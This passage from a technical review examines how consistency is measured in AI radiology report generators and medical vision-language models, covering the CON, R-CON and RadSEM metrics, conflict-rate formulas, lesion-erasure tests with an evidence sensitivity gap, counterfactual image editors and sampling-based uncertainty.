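These numbers come from older systems, dating from 2020 to 2024, and there seem to be no published CON or R-CON scores for any current generator. In September 2026, Jeong and colleagues compared nine generators using nine different scores, but every score compared a report with its own reference, not with the report on another patient.

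Hou and colleagues conclude from R-CON that ICON is the most consistent system, but that ranking depends on accuracy. On CON alone, ICON leads ORGAN by only 0.006 on MIMIC-CXR and trails it on MIMIC-ABN. Dividing R-CON by CON gives a weighted average of $\tau$, which is 0.46 for ICON and 0.37 for ORGAN on MIMIC-CXR. Nearly all of ICON's R-CON lead on that dataset therefore comes from matching the radiologists better rather than from greater consistency.

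For comparison with 0.351, a generator that reproduced every radiologist's report word for word would score at least 0.5, because a pair only qualifies if the radiologists' reports overlap by that much. This assumes that both steps count entities in the same way. All five systems fall well short of 0.5. But CON is an average share of matching words, so it doesn't show how often two reports contradict each other. It is also a single figure for the whole test set, which has 1,379 samples with a pleural effusion and 106 with a pneumothorax, so a system could contradict itself on every pneumothorax while barely lowering its score.

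### How to beat the measure with one word

Suppose the generator had written only "Cardiomegaly." for patient B. That one entity also appears in the generated report on patient A, so CON is 1/1. It also appears in the radiologist's report on patient B, so $\tau$ is 1 and R-CON is perfect too. Both measures therefore give a perfect score to a report that omits the effusion. Dividing by the number of distinct entities in the two reports, instead of by the size of the smaller set, would reduce CON to 1/6, but would also penalise a short report that omits only trivial details.

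R-CON was supposed to expose systems that are consistent because they ignore the image, but it fails when a system gives every image the same, sufficiently short report. A system that writes "Effusion." under every X-ray has a CON of 1. Its $\tau$ is 1 whenever the radiologist reported an effusion, which Johnson and colleagues found in about 23% of MIMIC-CXR reports. Its R-CON would therefore be about 0.23, well above ICON's 0.163. This estimate is rough, since the test set differs from the whole collection and "effusions" may not match "effusion", but a useful measure should not rank such a system anywhere near first place.

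Judging equivalence from text causes a different problem, because a report may leave out details needed to compare two patients. In a pair that Hou and colleagues present as a success, the radiologist described "bilateral pleural effusions" in one patient and "extensive bilateral pleural effusions" in the other. ICON's reports described the first patient's effusions as small and the second's as moderate. The radiologist's report on the first patient didn't give a size, so someone would have to look at the X-rays to judge whether the patients are equivalent. ICON's report on the first patient also described the central line as removed, while the radiologist wrote that it was still in place.

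A simple control, computing the same overlap for patients who are not equivalent, would help with several of these weaknesses. Lotfinia and colleagues did something similar when they swapped in X-rays with the opposite label. The fixed report scores 1.000 on those pairs too, so the control would reveal that it does not distinguish between patients. The gap between the two scores, which Hou and colleagues do not report, would be far more informative than either score alone.

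### Comparing reports finding by finding

Newer scores account for negation explicitly. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares reports one finding at a time. A language model (GPT-5 in their experiments) first rewrites each report as a list of short sentences, each with one body site and one finding. "Both costophrenic angles are sharp" becomes two sentences, one for each side. The model then pairs sentences from the two reports, but it may not pair two that cannot both be true of the same patient at the same time. "Effusion" and "no effusion" therefore stay unmatched and receive no credit.

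Ordinary code does the rest. A pair of equivalent sentences earns a credit of 1. If one sentence is merely broader than the other, such as "left lung nodule" against "left upper-lobe nodule", the credit falls to a third, and missing details such as size can reduce it by up to half. For each class of finding $c$, abnormal or normal, let $M_c$ be the total credit and $U_c$ the number of unmatched sentences in both reports together. Then

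$$F_c = \frac{2M_c}{2M_c + U_c}, \qquad \text{RadSEM} = 0.9\,F_{\text{abnormal}} + 0.1\,F_{\text{normal}}.$$

(If every sentence in a class has a partner, a separate rule applies and the class scores at or close to 1. If a class is absent from both reports, the other one gets all the weight.)

The two reports discussed earlier, which agreed on five normal findings but contradicted each other on an effusion, got a GREEN score of 0.83. Under RadSEM, the only abnormal sentence has no match, so $F_{\text{abnormal}}$ is 0. The normal class has five matches and one unmatched sentence, "no effusion", so $F_{\text{normal}}$ is 10/11. The overall RadSEM score is 0.09.

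This is a big improvement, with two catches. If the second report had left out the effusion instead of denying it, the score would be 0.10, so RadSEM barely distinguishes silence from contradiction. And agreement on other abnormalities can still hide a conflict. In a chest X-ray example from Yang and colleagues, the candidate report denies a mild scoliosis and a prominent aortic knob (a bulge of the main artery near the heart), both of which the reference report describes. The reports agree on four other abnormal findings and fifteen normal ones:

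$$0.9 \times \frac{8}{8+2} + 0.1 \times \frac{30}{30+2} = 0.814.$$

The reports contain two outright contradictions and still score above 0.8. The list of unmatched sentences is more useful than the score for finding conflicts. It includes both "Spine has mild scoliosis" and "Spine shows no scoliotic curvature", but the reader still has to notice that they are about the same finding.

To test the score, Yang and colleagues took 2,448 MRI, CT and X-ray reports from one hospital and made five versions of each. In the first, they only changed the wording. They changed one abnormal finding to normal in the second, two in the third, and all of them in the fourth. In the fifth, they inverted every statement. A good score should fall from each version to the next.

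RadSEM put all five versions in the right order for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 22.4% for the next best, RaTEScore, which compares medical terms by meaning, and 5.3% for GREEN. The step from the harmless rewording to the version with one denied finding matters most here, because conflicting reports differ in the same way, with one denying an abnormality that the other describes. RadSEM scored the rewording higher 95% of the time, and GREEN only 54%. BLEU-1, which counts shared words, scored the fully inverted report above the fourth version in 65% of cases, because inverting the normal statements brings back disease terms.

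GREEN can detect negation, though. In a second test, each metric compared a short piece of report text with a paraphrase and with a version that reversed its meaning. GREEN scored the paraphrase higher in 98.0% of 599 cases, close to RadSEM's 99.7%, while RaTEScore did so in 62.4%. GREEN seems to detect a reversed statement when there is little other text, but to miss it or give it too little weight in a full report.

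The design of the stress test favours RadSEM. Yang and colleagues built the five versions by editing the same kind of one-finding sentences that RadSEM uses, as they acknowledge. GPT-5 also both wrote the test reports and did RadSEM's matching, and radiologists did not systematically check the matches. All the pairs tested were made up of a report and an edited copy of it. The formula treats both reports alike, so it could also be used to compare reports on two patients, but that use is untested.

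### When the score follows the style

Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024), in *ReXamine-Global*, used 240 chest X-ray reports from six hospitals in six countries to measure how much automatic scores depend on writing style. They had GPT-4 rewrite each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then insert errors, to imitate a flawed AI report. They scored this imitation against both the radiologist's original and the restyled version without errors. The clinical errors were the same in both comparisons, but six of the seven metrics gave significantly different scores for all six hospitals, and the scores were always better when the styles matched. The exception was a metric that uses GPT-4 to compare the reports line by line and count the lines that need correcting.

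Jeong and colleagues found that the effect is large enough to change which system looks best. They rescored the same reports from nine generators on four collections against their rewritten references, using up to twelve versions of each reference. With the original MIMIC-CXR references, RadCliQ, a metric that combines several other scores, put a generator called Libra significantly ahead of another called CheXOne. CheXOne was significantly ahead with six of the twelve rewritings, four gave a tie, and two kept Libra ahead.

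Some of these shifts come from the choice of a single word. The generator MedVersa used "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on one collection. MedGemma-4B used it in only 0.7%, because that model tends to describe the heart and the mediastinum (the middle of the chest) separately. When Jeong and colleagues merged the two descriptions in the reference reports, MedVersa's RadCliQ score improved and MedGemma-4B's got worse.

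CRIMSON was the steadiest of the metrics they examined closely. It uses a language model to judge the report and ignores normal findings by design. Its typical shift was about a third of GREEN's and about a ninth of the shift in the score based on RadGraph entities. They did not test RadSEM, but it should also be fairly robust in this respect, since normal findings make up only a tenth of its score when both normal and abnormal findings are present.

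CON uses RadGraph entities both to pick pairs of equivalent patients and to compare their generated reports, so writing style affects both steps. When picking pairs, it will tend to miss equivalent patients whose radiologists write differently, and to accept patients whose radiologists merely use the same stock phrases. Style should matter less when comparing the generated reports, because a single system wrote both, but it matters again when comparing CON between systems. If a system lists the same ten normal findings for every patient, any two of its reports will share many entities, and its CON will rise without any improvement in how it handles lesions.

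### How much conflict to expect from accuracy alone

It is simpler to count conflicts about one lesion at a time. The rates of 32% and 45% estimated earlier both come from one formula. Suppose a generator reports a certain kind of lesion with probability $s$ when it is present. Two equivalent patients get conflicting reports if the generator finds the first lesion and misses the second, which has probability $s(1-s)$, or the other way round, which has the same probability. If the errors are independent,

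$$P(\text{conflict}) = 2s(1-s).$$

A generator that finds 90% of lesions will therefore give conflicting reports on 18% of equivalent pairs. To get below 1%, it would have to find 99.5% of lesions. The formula counts a lesion that the report doesn't mention as a miss, so in some of these conflicts one report describes the lesion and the other doesn't mention it. The formula also works for healthy patients if $s$ is replaced with the rate of false findings.

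The results that Hou and colleagues give for ICON on MIMIC-CXR include the share of each abnormality that its reports mention, so we can work out what to expect:

| Finding | Share that ICON reported | Expected conflicts if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 82.7% | 28.6% |
| Pneumothorax | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| Lung lesion | 17.7% | 29.1% |

ICON finds most effusions but misses most lung lesions, yet its expected conflict rates for the two findings are almost identical. A conflict rate alone doesn't show whether a system is fairly good or very poor, because a system that misses nearly everything rarely produces conflicting reports.

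The formula is most useful as a baseline for an observed conflict rate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes for the two patients in a pair (1 for found, 0 for missed), the conflict rate becomes $2s(1-s)(1-\rho)$. A rate below the baseline means that the generator tends to find both lesions or miss both. Such a rate is not necessarily reassuring, because it often means that the misses are systematic, as when a generator finds every large effusion and misses every thin one.

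A rate above the baseline means that each pair tends to combine an easy case with a hard one. The lesions might differ in size, or one image might be sharp and the other blurred. When accuracy is high, the rate can't rise far above the baseline, because every conflict includes one miss. At $s = 0.9$ the rate cannot exceed 20%. If the observed rate is 25%, the generator is finding fewer than 90% of the lesions in those pairs, or the labels are wrong.

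The choice of pairs alone can change the rate. If half of all effusions are large and always reported, and the other half are small and reported 80% of the time, then $s$ is 0.9 overall.

| How the pairs are chosen | Conflict rate |
|---|---|
| Both effusions the same size | 16% |
| At random | 18% |
| One large, one small | 20% |

All three rows use the same generator. Pairs matched by text will be a mixture of the three, because radiologists often leave out the size. The differences are also small, so distinguishing 16% from 18% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 1,500 independent pairs.

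Labelling errors inflate the count in the same way. If a tool such as CheXbert mislabels 5% of reports at random, a generator that never contradicts itself will appear to do so in 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). That is more than half of the 18% expected from a generator that finds 90% of lesions. A person should therefore read at least a sample of the apparent conflicts before anyone reports the rate.

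## Testing by removing or altering the lesion

Even carefully matched patients may differ in ways that justify different reports. Editing one patient's image avoids the need for matching. If a program erases only the polyp from a colonoscopy image, the patient, camera and lighting stay the same, and the answer about the polyp should change. If the program edits a patch of healthy tissue instead, the answer should stay the same. Nearly all tests of this kind use yes/no questions, and only a few use free descriptions or full reports.

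### What a correct answer can hide

A model can score well on unaltered images without using the lesions at all. In the erasure study by Gurram and colleagues, the colonoscopy images without polyps all show normal landmarks, such as the caecum (the pouch where the large bowel begins). A model that answered "no" whenever it recognised a landmark, and "yes" otherwise, could score about as well as a model that found the polyps. Testing on more images of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, because the polyp and the background change together from one image to the next.

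Separating the effect of the polyp from that of the background requires an image with the same background but no polyp. Swapping in another patient's image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with chest X-rays, changes both the lesion and the background. Erasing only the lesion preserves the background, but the edit leaves traces. A classifier that Gurram and colleagues trained to detect this kind of edit distinguished edited from unedited images with an AUC of 0.826. A vision-language model might detect the same traces and answer "no" because of them when asked whether there is a polyp, which would be easy to mistake for careful reading of the image.

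### The same edit in two places

To deal with this, Gurram and colleagues made two edited copies of each of 219 images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. Each image had a lesion that experts had outlined. In one copy, a program called LaMa filled the outlined area, plus a margin of 5 pixels, with invented tissue. In the other, the control, LaMa filled an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion untouched. The original and both copies came with the same yes/no question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?". The study also included 288 unedited images without a lesion, with similar questions.

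A model could answer the question, refer the case to a person or ask for a better image. Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as denied if the model answers that it is absent or refers the case. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit}).$$

A model that ignores the lesion scores zero, whatever it does instead:

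| How the model answers | Lesion erased | Control edit | Unedited, no lesion | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the lesion | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Always "yes" | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Always "no" | No | No | No | 0 |
| "No" if the image looks edited, otherwise "yes" | No | No | Yes | 0 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon reported 58.9% of the erased lesions as absent. It also reported about 11.9% of lesions as absent after a control edit that left them in place, so its ESG is 0.589 − 0.119 = 0.470.

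The share of images for which a model was right about both copies is at least its ESG and at most the share of erased lesions that it said were absent. Gemini 4 Argon was therefore right about both copies in between 47% and 59% of cases.

### How the commercial models did

Gurram and colleagues ran each of nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google once. The table shows five of them, plus an older open model in the last row. The "Lesions found" column covers the original images and the control edits.

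| Model | Lesions found | Erased lesions reported | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

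The nine commercial models found 82.9% to 88.8% of the lesions, and still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the lesions after LaMa had erased them. The two Gemini models would score the same on an accuracy test, but the rates at which they reported erased lesions differed by 20 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported fewer erased lesions than any commercial model, but only because it had missed most lesions before they were erased.

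None of the nine models reported a finding when the image was a blank grey square, so the question alone did not produce these answers. A general habit of answering "yes" does not explain them either, since the same models reported findings on only 9.0% to 30.9% of the unedited lesion-free images. Something that remained in the edited images led to the answers, but the study did not establish whether it was the organ, an instrument, the surrounding tissue or a remnant of the lesion.

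Some of these answers may not be errors. About half the questions were general, such as "Is there an abnormality?", and "yes" is correct if the image contains another abnormality. When the question named the finding, the range for erased lesions drops to 37.7–53.5%. The difference is largest in colonoscopy, where the nine models reported an average of 26.9% of erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp and 52.4% when it didn't.

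Results also varied by type of image. Gemini 4 Argon had an ESG of 0.69 in colonoscopy and 0.20 on chest X-rays. Claude Opus 5.5 scored −0.05 on chest X-rays, which means that it denied lesions slightly more often when they were present than when they were gone. (That figure rests on 41 lesions, so "no sensitivity at all" is a fairer reading than "reversed".)

Better prompts and higher reasoning settings helped little. Gurram and colleagues tested three of the models on 150 of the cases, using a warning that the question might name a finding that isn't there, a set of solved examples, each provider's highest reasoning setting and a few other variations. The models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of erased lesions in every condition.

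In a smaller experiment that was closer to report writing, the same three models were given 36 of the cases, before and after erasure, with the prompt "Describe any abnormal findings in this image." GPT-6 Astra mentioned the lesion in 83.3% of the original images and 47.2% of the erased ones. The figures were 86.1% and 52.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 69.4% and 38.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models therefore still often mentioned erased lesions when they answered in free text, but this evidence is weak because there were few cases, the comparison had no control edit, and GPT-6 Astra judged all the descriptions, including its own.

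### Was the lesion really gone?

The results so far assume that the erasures removed the finding. Gurram and colleagues had a radiologist and, for colonoscopy, a gastroenterologist check this. The specialists saw one image at a time with its question and didn't know which images had been edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of the 36 images erased with LaMa.

The acceptance criterion, set in advance, required the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for this share to be no more than 10%. With 36 images, a single erasure that still showed the finding was enough to fail. That is a strict standard, but 16 such erasures far exceeded it. The specialists also reported findings in 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images, so false alarms might explain a few of the 16, but hardly all.

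The other 20 erasures, which the specialists accepted, are more useful. The nine models still reported the finding in 43.3% of these (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%), and individual models reported it in 5 to 12 of the 20. On 31 unedited images that the specialists confirmed as lesion-free, the same models reported a finding 15.8% of the time. When the specialists still saw the finding in an erased image, the models reported it 64.6% of the time. Leftover traces of lesions therefore inflate the main result but don't account for all of it.

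The remaining rate is uncertain. The 20 accepted images include five for which the specialist answered "cannot tell", and without them the rate is 37.8%. Only one specialist read each type of image, and another might reject some of the 20. In an earlier round with two trainee physicians, neither trainee saw the finding in 10 of the 32 erased images, and the models reported it in 26% of those 10 (10% to 42%). The study's threshold required the lower limit to be above 20%, so this result missed it. The specialist results are interim because the round stays open to more radiologists until January 2027 at the latest. The gastroenterologist is one of the paper's authors, although he read the images without labels, as the other readers did.

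A lesion can also leave signs outside its outline. A brain tumour pushes the tissue around it aside, and a breast mass can cast a shadow on ultrasound. If a model reports a tumour because of displaced tissue, it is arguably reading the image correctly. Gurram and colleagues left out 623 diffuse chest X-ray findings because they don't suit erasure. They also doubt that filling in the outline of a pneumothorax removes it, because a radiologist recognises a collapsed lung partly by what is missing beyond the lung's edge.

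### Half a lesion, and an edit beside it

The control edit is in a different place from the erasure, so it does not show whether an edit at the lesion's location could change the answer while leaving the lesion in place. Gurram and colleagues tested this on an early version of a small model they had trained on edited images, not on the commercial models. They used 143 lesions that this model had found in the original images.

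| What LaMa changed | Lesions denied |
|---|---|
| An area elsewhere in the image | 4.2% |
| A ring around the intact lesion | 7.7% |
| The whole lesion, with its pixels then pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion | 19.6% |
| The whole lesion | 86.7% |

The answers mostly changed with how much of the lesion was left. Editing near the lesion had little effect with LaMa. With TELEA, an older program, editing a ring around the lesion raised denials to 20.3%, compared with 12.6% for an edit elsewhere. This difference was large enough to trigger the study's warning for a location effect.

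The choice of program affected the commercial models too. On 125 of the cases, Gemini 4 Argon reported 32.8% of the lesions that LaMa had erased but only 8.8% of those that TELEA had erased. Its ESG barely changed, though, rising from 0.536 to 0.560. These figures imply that the model denied about 35% of intact lesions after a TELEA control edit, compared with about 14% after a LaMa one. It was responding to TELEA's traces, and without the control edit the drop to 8.8% would have looked like a great improvement.

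### The same patient with no edit at all

Doctors don't normally ask about edited images, so Gurram and colleagues also used pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos. One frame showed a polyp, and the other showed the same bowel without one, seconds earlier or later. They took 103 pairs from REAL-Colon, a public set of videos from four centres, and 116 from LDPolypVideo, which comes from a single hospital. They asked "Is there a polyp in this image?" about both frames in each pair.

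The natural ESG is the share of polyp-free frames where the AI system reports that there is no polyp, minus the share of frames with a polyp where it reports the same. A request for a better image does not count as a report of no polyp, so on a frame with a polyp it is scored as "found".

| Model | REAL-Colon: polyps found | Polyp-free frames denied | Natural ESG | LDPolypVideo: polyps found | Polyp-free frames denied | Natural ESG |
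|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.0% | 78.6% | 0.466 | 71.6% | 81.0% | 0.526 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.9% | 73.8% | 0.447 | 62.9% | 83.6% | 0.466 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 68.0% | 0.320 | 55.2% | 75.0% | 0.302 |

These models also make many errors on real images of the same patient, so editing does not fully explain the weakness. On REAL-Colon, they failed to deny a polyp in 21% to 32% of the polyp-free frames. That is close to the 26.9% average for erased polyps when the question mentioned a polyp, although the images and the set of models differ.

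The bigger change is in missed polyps. Gemini 4 Argon found every polyp in the colonoscopy part of the erasure test, which uses stills from public collections, but missed about three in ten in the video frames. A clinic's images probably resemble the video frames more closely.

Natural pairs are also imperfect, because the two frames differ in viewpoint and lighting as well as in the polyp. REAL-Colon marks only polyps that doctors removed, so a "polyp-free" frame may contain a small one. Training a model on erased images greatly raised its ESG but didn't change its natural ESG on REAL-Colon, so good scores on edited images don't guarantee good scores on natural pairs.

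### Programs that add, remove and resize findings

LaMa can only remove things. Adding an effusion, or enlarging a small one, requires a program that can draw disease. The earlier program of this kind for chest X-rays is RadEdit, which Pérez-García and colleagues published in 2024. It is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, and it edits an X-ray according to a text instruction and masks that limit where the image may change. Its developers used it to stress-test classifiers and programs that outline structures, not models that write text. According to Gurram and colleagues, it had neither a matched control edit nor a check by clinicians.

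Newer editors mainly try to avoid unwanted changes. In *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, Min, You and colleagues (2026) show examples of earlier editors changing the patient's apparent age or race while adding lung fluid to an X-ray. Their editor, InstructX2X, learned from 19,204 pairs of X-rays, each pair taken of one patient at different times, and it can change only the region that the instruction concerns. They check its output with separate programs that estimate disease, race and age from an X-ray, and they compare the overall statistics of edited and real images to test realism.

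Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, protect the rest of the image more directly. Their program draws a complete edited X-ray $y$ and then blends it with the original $x$, using a mask $A$ that runs from 0 to 1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1 - A)\,x + A\,y.$$

Where the mask is 0, the edit leaves the original pixels unchanged. The mask may still be in the wrong place, so Afaq and Raza count an edit as valid only if the program produces a usable image, makes the requested change, alters no other finding or device, and leaves no visible artefacts. By this standard, 93.5% of 2,400 edits were valid. Two readers who did not know which program had made each image reviewed 240 of the requests and put the share of valid edits at 93.3%.

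These requirements conflict. An editor that returned the original image would preserve everything but fail to make the requested change. Afaq and Raza saw a milder form of this problem when they removed the part of training that rewards making the requested change. The program disturbed the rest of the image less than ever, but the share of valid edits fell to 77.8%.

Both teams also tested RadEdit, which allows a comparison:

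| Measure | Tested by | InstructX2X | RadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended findings present (AUROC) | Min and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Race preserved (AUROC) | Min and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Age preserved (correlation) | Min and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Valid edits | Afaq and Raza | 79.1% | 82.7% |
| Edits with an unwanted change | Afaq and Raza | 8.0% | 7.0% |

InstructX2X does clearly better than the other editor in its own developers' tests but slightly worse in the other team's, where a third editor, built by that team, ranks first. Each team trained its editor for its own goals and then tested it against them. Anyone using an editor to test a report generator should probably recheck a sample of the editor's images instead of relying on the published scores.

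The results of the reader checks differ even more. Afaq and Raza's readers accepted 93% of edits, while Gurram and colleagues' specialists accepted 20 of 36. The studies differ in their programs and findings, and also in the task they gave readers. Afaq and Raza's readers judged each image against the requested change, so they knew what should have appeared or disappeared. The specialists saw an image and a question, as a model does, which seems the better check for this purpose.

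Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, use two further checks that need no human reader. The editor should return the original image when asked for no change, and also when asked to make a change and then reverse it. They can also use the editor to alter the patient's apparent age or sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, while trying to keep the disease constant, which would be useful for invariance tests. But when they changed only the direction of the beam, a classifier gave the original effusion label for just 72.6% of the images. The classifier's own mistakes account for some of the shortfall, but the edit may also have altered the effusion, so a change in the report would be only weak evidence that the reporting system had failed the test.

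Failures can be harder to notice when scans are produced from text instructions. *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand CTs* (2026) tested five programs that generate a CT scan from a written report. It inserted the same sentence into each report, saying either that there was a pleural effusion on both sides or that there was none. With two of the five programs, whether the resulting scan showed an effusion depended partly on the other findings in the report. If a tester doesn't check that each scan matches the inserted sentence, a report generator that correctly describes a mismatched scan will be marked wrong.

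### Removal tests on full reports

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator*, ran a removal test on two older report generators, R2Gen and R2GenCMN. For each generator, they trained an image editor on X-rays paired with the generator's own reports, so that the editor learned which image features lead the generator to report a finding such as an enlarged heart. They then deleted a finding from a report's list, used the editor to redraw the X-ray to match, and ran the generator on the new image. In 569 such removals, the finding disappeared from the new report 71.2% of the time for R2Gen and 69.0% of the time for R2GenCMN.

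The remaining 30% isn't comparable to the figure for erased lesions that commercial models still reported, because the two measure different things. Fang and colleagues wanted to explain what had triggered each finding, and their edited X-rays don't have to look disease-free to a radiologist. When a finding stayed in the report, the editor may have failed to remove it from the X-ray, or the generator may have reported it even though it was gone. The test also lacks a control edit, so some findings may have vanished only because the editor redrew the whole X-ray.

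*SliceWorld* (2026) intervenes inside the report generator instead. The system writes reports on CT scans and keeps its information about focal lesions in a separate internal component. Setting that component to zero moderately reduced what the reports said about such lesions, rarely changed other findings, and had almost no effect on reports for scans without lesions. The paper avoids calling this lesion removal. The result shows that the wording of the reports depends on the component, but it doesn't show whether the component depends on the lesion in the scan.

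### Finding the size at which a report flips

Erasure compares a whole lesion with no lesion, and a graded series of lesion variants can cover the range in between. A tester would take one chest CT without nodules and insert the same nodule at 4 mm, 6 mm, 8 mm and so on up to 30 mm. They would then generate a report on each version and record the size at which a report first mentions the nodule. The tester would then repeat the series with other patients' scans, or hold the size constant and vary the density.

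Suppose three patients give these (invented) results:

| Nodule size | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 10 mm | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 14 mm | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| 20 mm | Reported | Reported | Reported |

Patient A's report conflicts with the other two at 10 mm, and patient C's does at 14 mm. All three reports agree at 6 mm and 20 mm, although at 6 mm this is because the system misses every nodule.

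More generally, let $F(s)$ be the share of patients whose report has flipped by size $s$. If each report flips only once, two randomly chosen patients with identical nodules of that size get conflicting reports with probability

$$P(\text{conflict at size } s) = 2F(s)\,(1 - F(s)).$$

This is the earlier formula for independent errors, except that the detection rate now depends on size. The conflict rate peaks at 50%, at the size where half the reports have flipped. Consistency depends on how widely the flip points are spread, not on where they lie. A system that flipped at exactly 12 mm in every patient would never give conflicting reports on identical nodules, but it would miss every nodule below 12 mm.

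In the nodule experiment by Koser and colleagues, MedGemma 1.5's scores varied more between nodule-free patients than inserting a 20 mm nodule changed them. A report generator may well behave the same way. If so, its flip points will differ widely between patients, and some reports may mention a nodule before anyone has inserted one.

A report could also flip more than once, mentioning the nodule at 8 mm, dropping it at 10 mm and mentioning it again at 12 mm. This would be a conflict within a single patient and a very clear sign of instability. Repeatedly halving the range between 4 mm and 30 mm locates a flip to within a millimetre in five further reports instead of 25, but this method assumes a single flip and would miss this pattern.

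Radiologists need to read the same series, because they have flip points too. They may overlook a 4 mm nodule or leave it out as trivial, and a generator that does the same isn't necessarily wrong. Sorting different patients' lesions by size is no substitute for a series. Gurram and colleagues sorted lesions this way for their erasure test. From the smallest quarter of lesions to the largest, the ESG rose from 0.200 to 0.418 for Claude Opus 5.5 but fell from 0.273 to 0.218 for GPT-6 Astra. Those groups differ in much more than size, so both trends are hard to interpret.

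For chest X-rays, producing the images is the difficult part. Changes in severity make up only 830 of the 29,197 editing operations (2.8%) in the data behind InstructX2X, so few of its training examples show a finding getting slightly bigger. *Towards Interpretable Counterfactual Generation via Multimodal Autoregression* (Ma, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that accepts instructions such as "Slight decrease in right pleural effusion", but "slight" is not a measurement. A simpler option might be to reuse Afaq and Raza's blending formula. If $y$ is the image with the lesion removed, multiplying the mask by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would fade the lesion in steps. This would vary the lesion's density, not its size, and radiologists would have to confirm that a half-faded lesion looks like a real faint one.

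None of the closest published tests ran a graded series of lesions through a system that writes full reports. Koser and colleagues varied the size and density of nodules but recorded yes/no answers. Gurram and colleagues also recorded yes/no answers and erased lesions in only a few steps, with most changes in answer coming between half a lesion and none. Fang and colleagues used full reports but only removed findings completely. For chest CT, Koser and colleagues' method already produces suitable scans, so the remaining step is to run a report generator on them and record each report's description of the nodule.

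## Repeated runs, reworded questions and answers that ignore the image

Conflicts are easiest to prove when the image stays the same, because testers don't have to match patients or check edits to the image. They can run the system again, reword the question or change the text that comes with the image. But a system can pass all of these tests by ignoring the image, just as a generator that writes one fixed report gets a perfect CON score.

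### Ten reports on one X-ray

A setting called temperature controls how much a report generator varies from run to run. If the model assigns word $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it draws that word with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 90% to "small effusion" and 10% to "no effusion". At temperature 1, two reports on the same X-ray conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%, and the conflict rate drops to 2.4%. A developer can make these conflicts rare by lowering the temperature, but this doesn't correct reports where the more likely phrase is wrong.

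Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning. Wang and colleagues had a generator write a main report on each X-ray, plus ten more at temperature 1. They score the uncertainty of each sentence with a variation ratio, which is the average share of the sentence's content that is missing from the sampled reports. If $V(s)$ is the set of RadGraph entities in sentence $s$, each with its label (such as "definitely absent"), and $V(r_k)$ is the set for sampled report $k$, then for $N$ samples

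$$U(s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(1 - \frac{|V(s) \cap V(r_k)|}{|V(s)|}\right).$$

Take a main report with the sentence "Small left pleural effusion", which has four entities, and these invented samples:

| Sampled reports | Entities shared | Uncertainty from each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with "Small left pleural effusion" | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 3 with "No pleural effusion" | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 that doesn't mention the pleura | 0 of 4 | 1 |

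The sentence's score is (3 × 0.75 + 1)/10, or 0.325. If the main report had read "No pleural effusion" instead, contradicting most of the samples, the score would rise only to 0.40, because "pleural" matches either way. If the main report had not mentioned the effusion, there would be no sentence to score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their sentence score does not account for omissions.

For whole reports, GREEN replaces the entity overlap, and uncertainty is the average of 1 − GREEN between the main report and each sample. Withholding the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty raised the average GREEN score of the rest by 10% for the generator RaDialog and by 9.2% for a second generator. Some of this gain comes from using GREEN both to choose the reports and to grade them. For RaDialog, the correlation between uncertainty and GREEN score was −0.53, compared with −0.39 for a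 baseline that only compares the wording of the samples. With RadGraph as the grading metric, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.25, so the GREEN-based method had little advantage over the baseline.

The sentence scores were better at identifying the least accurate sentence in a report than the most accurate one. RaDialog's most uncertain sentence was the least accurate in 82.9% of reports, but its least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. False sentences can get low uncertainty scores because the generator repeats some of them in nearly every sample. The method also did badly on pneumothorax, where the correlation between report uncertainty and GREEN was only −0.08. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the condition is rare, appearing in about 1% of the training cases.

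### What to do with the samples

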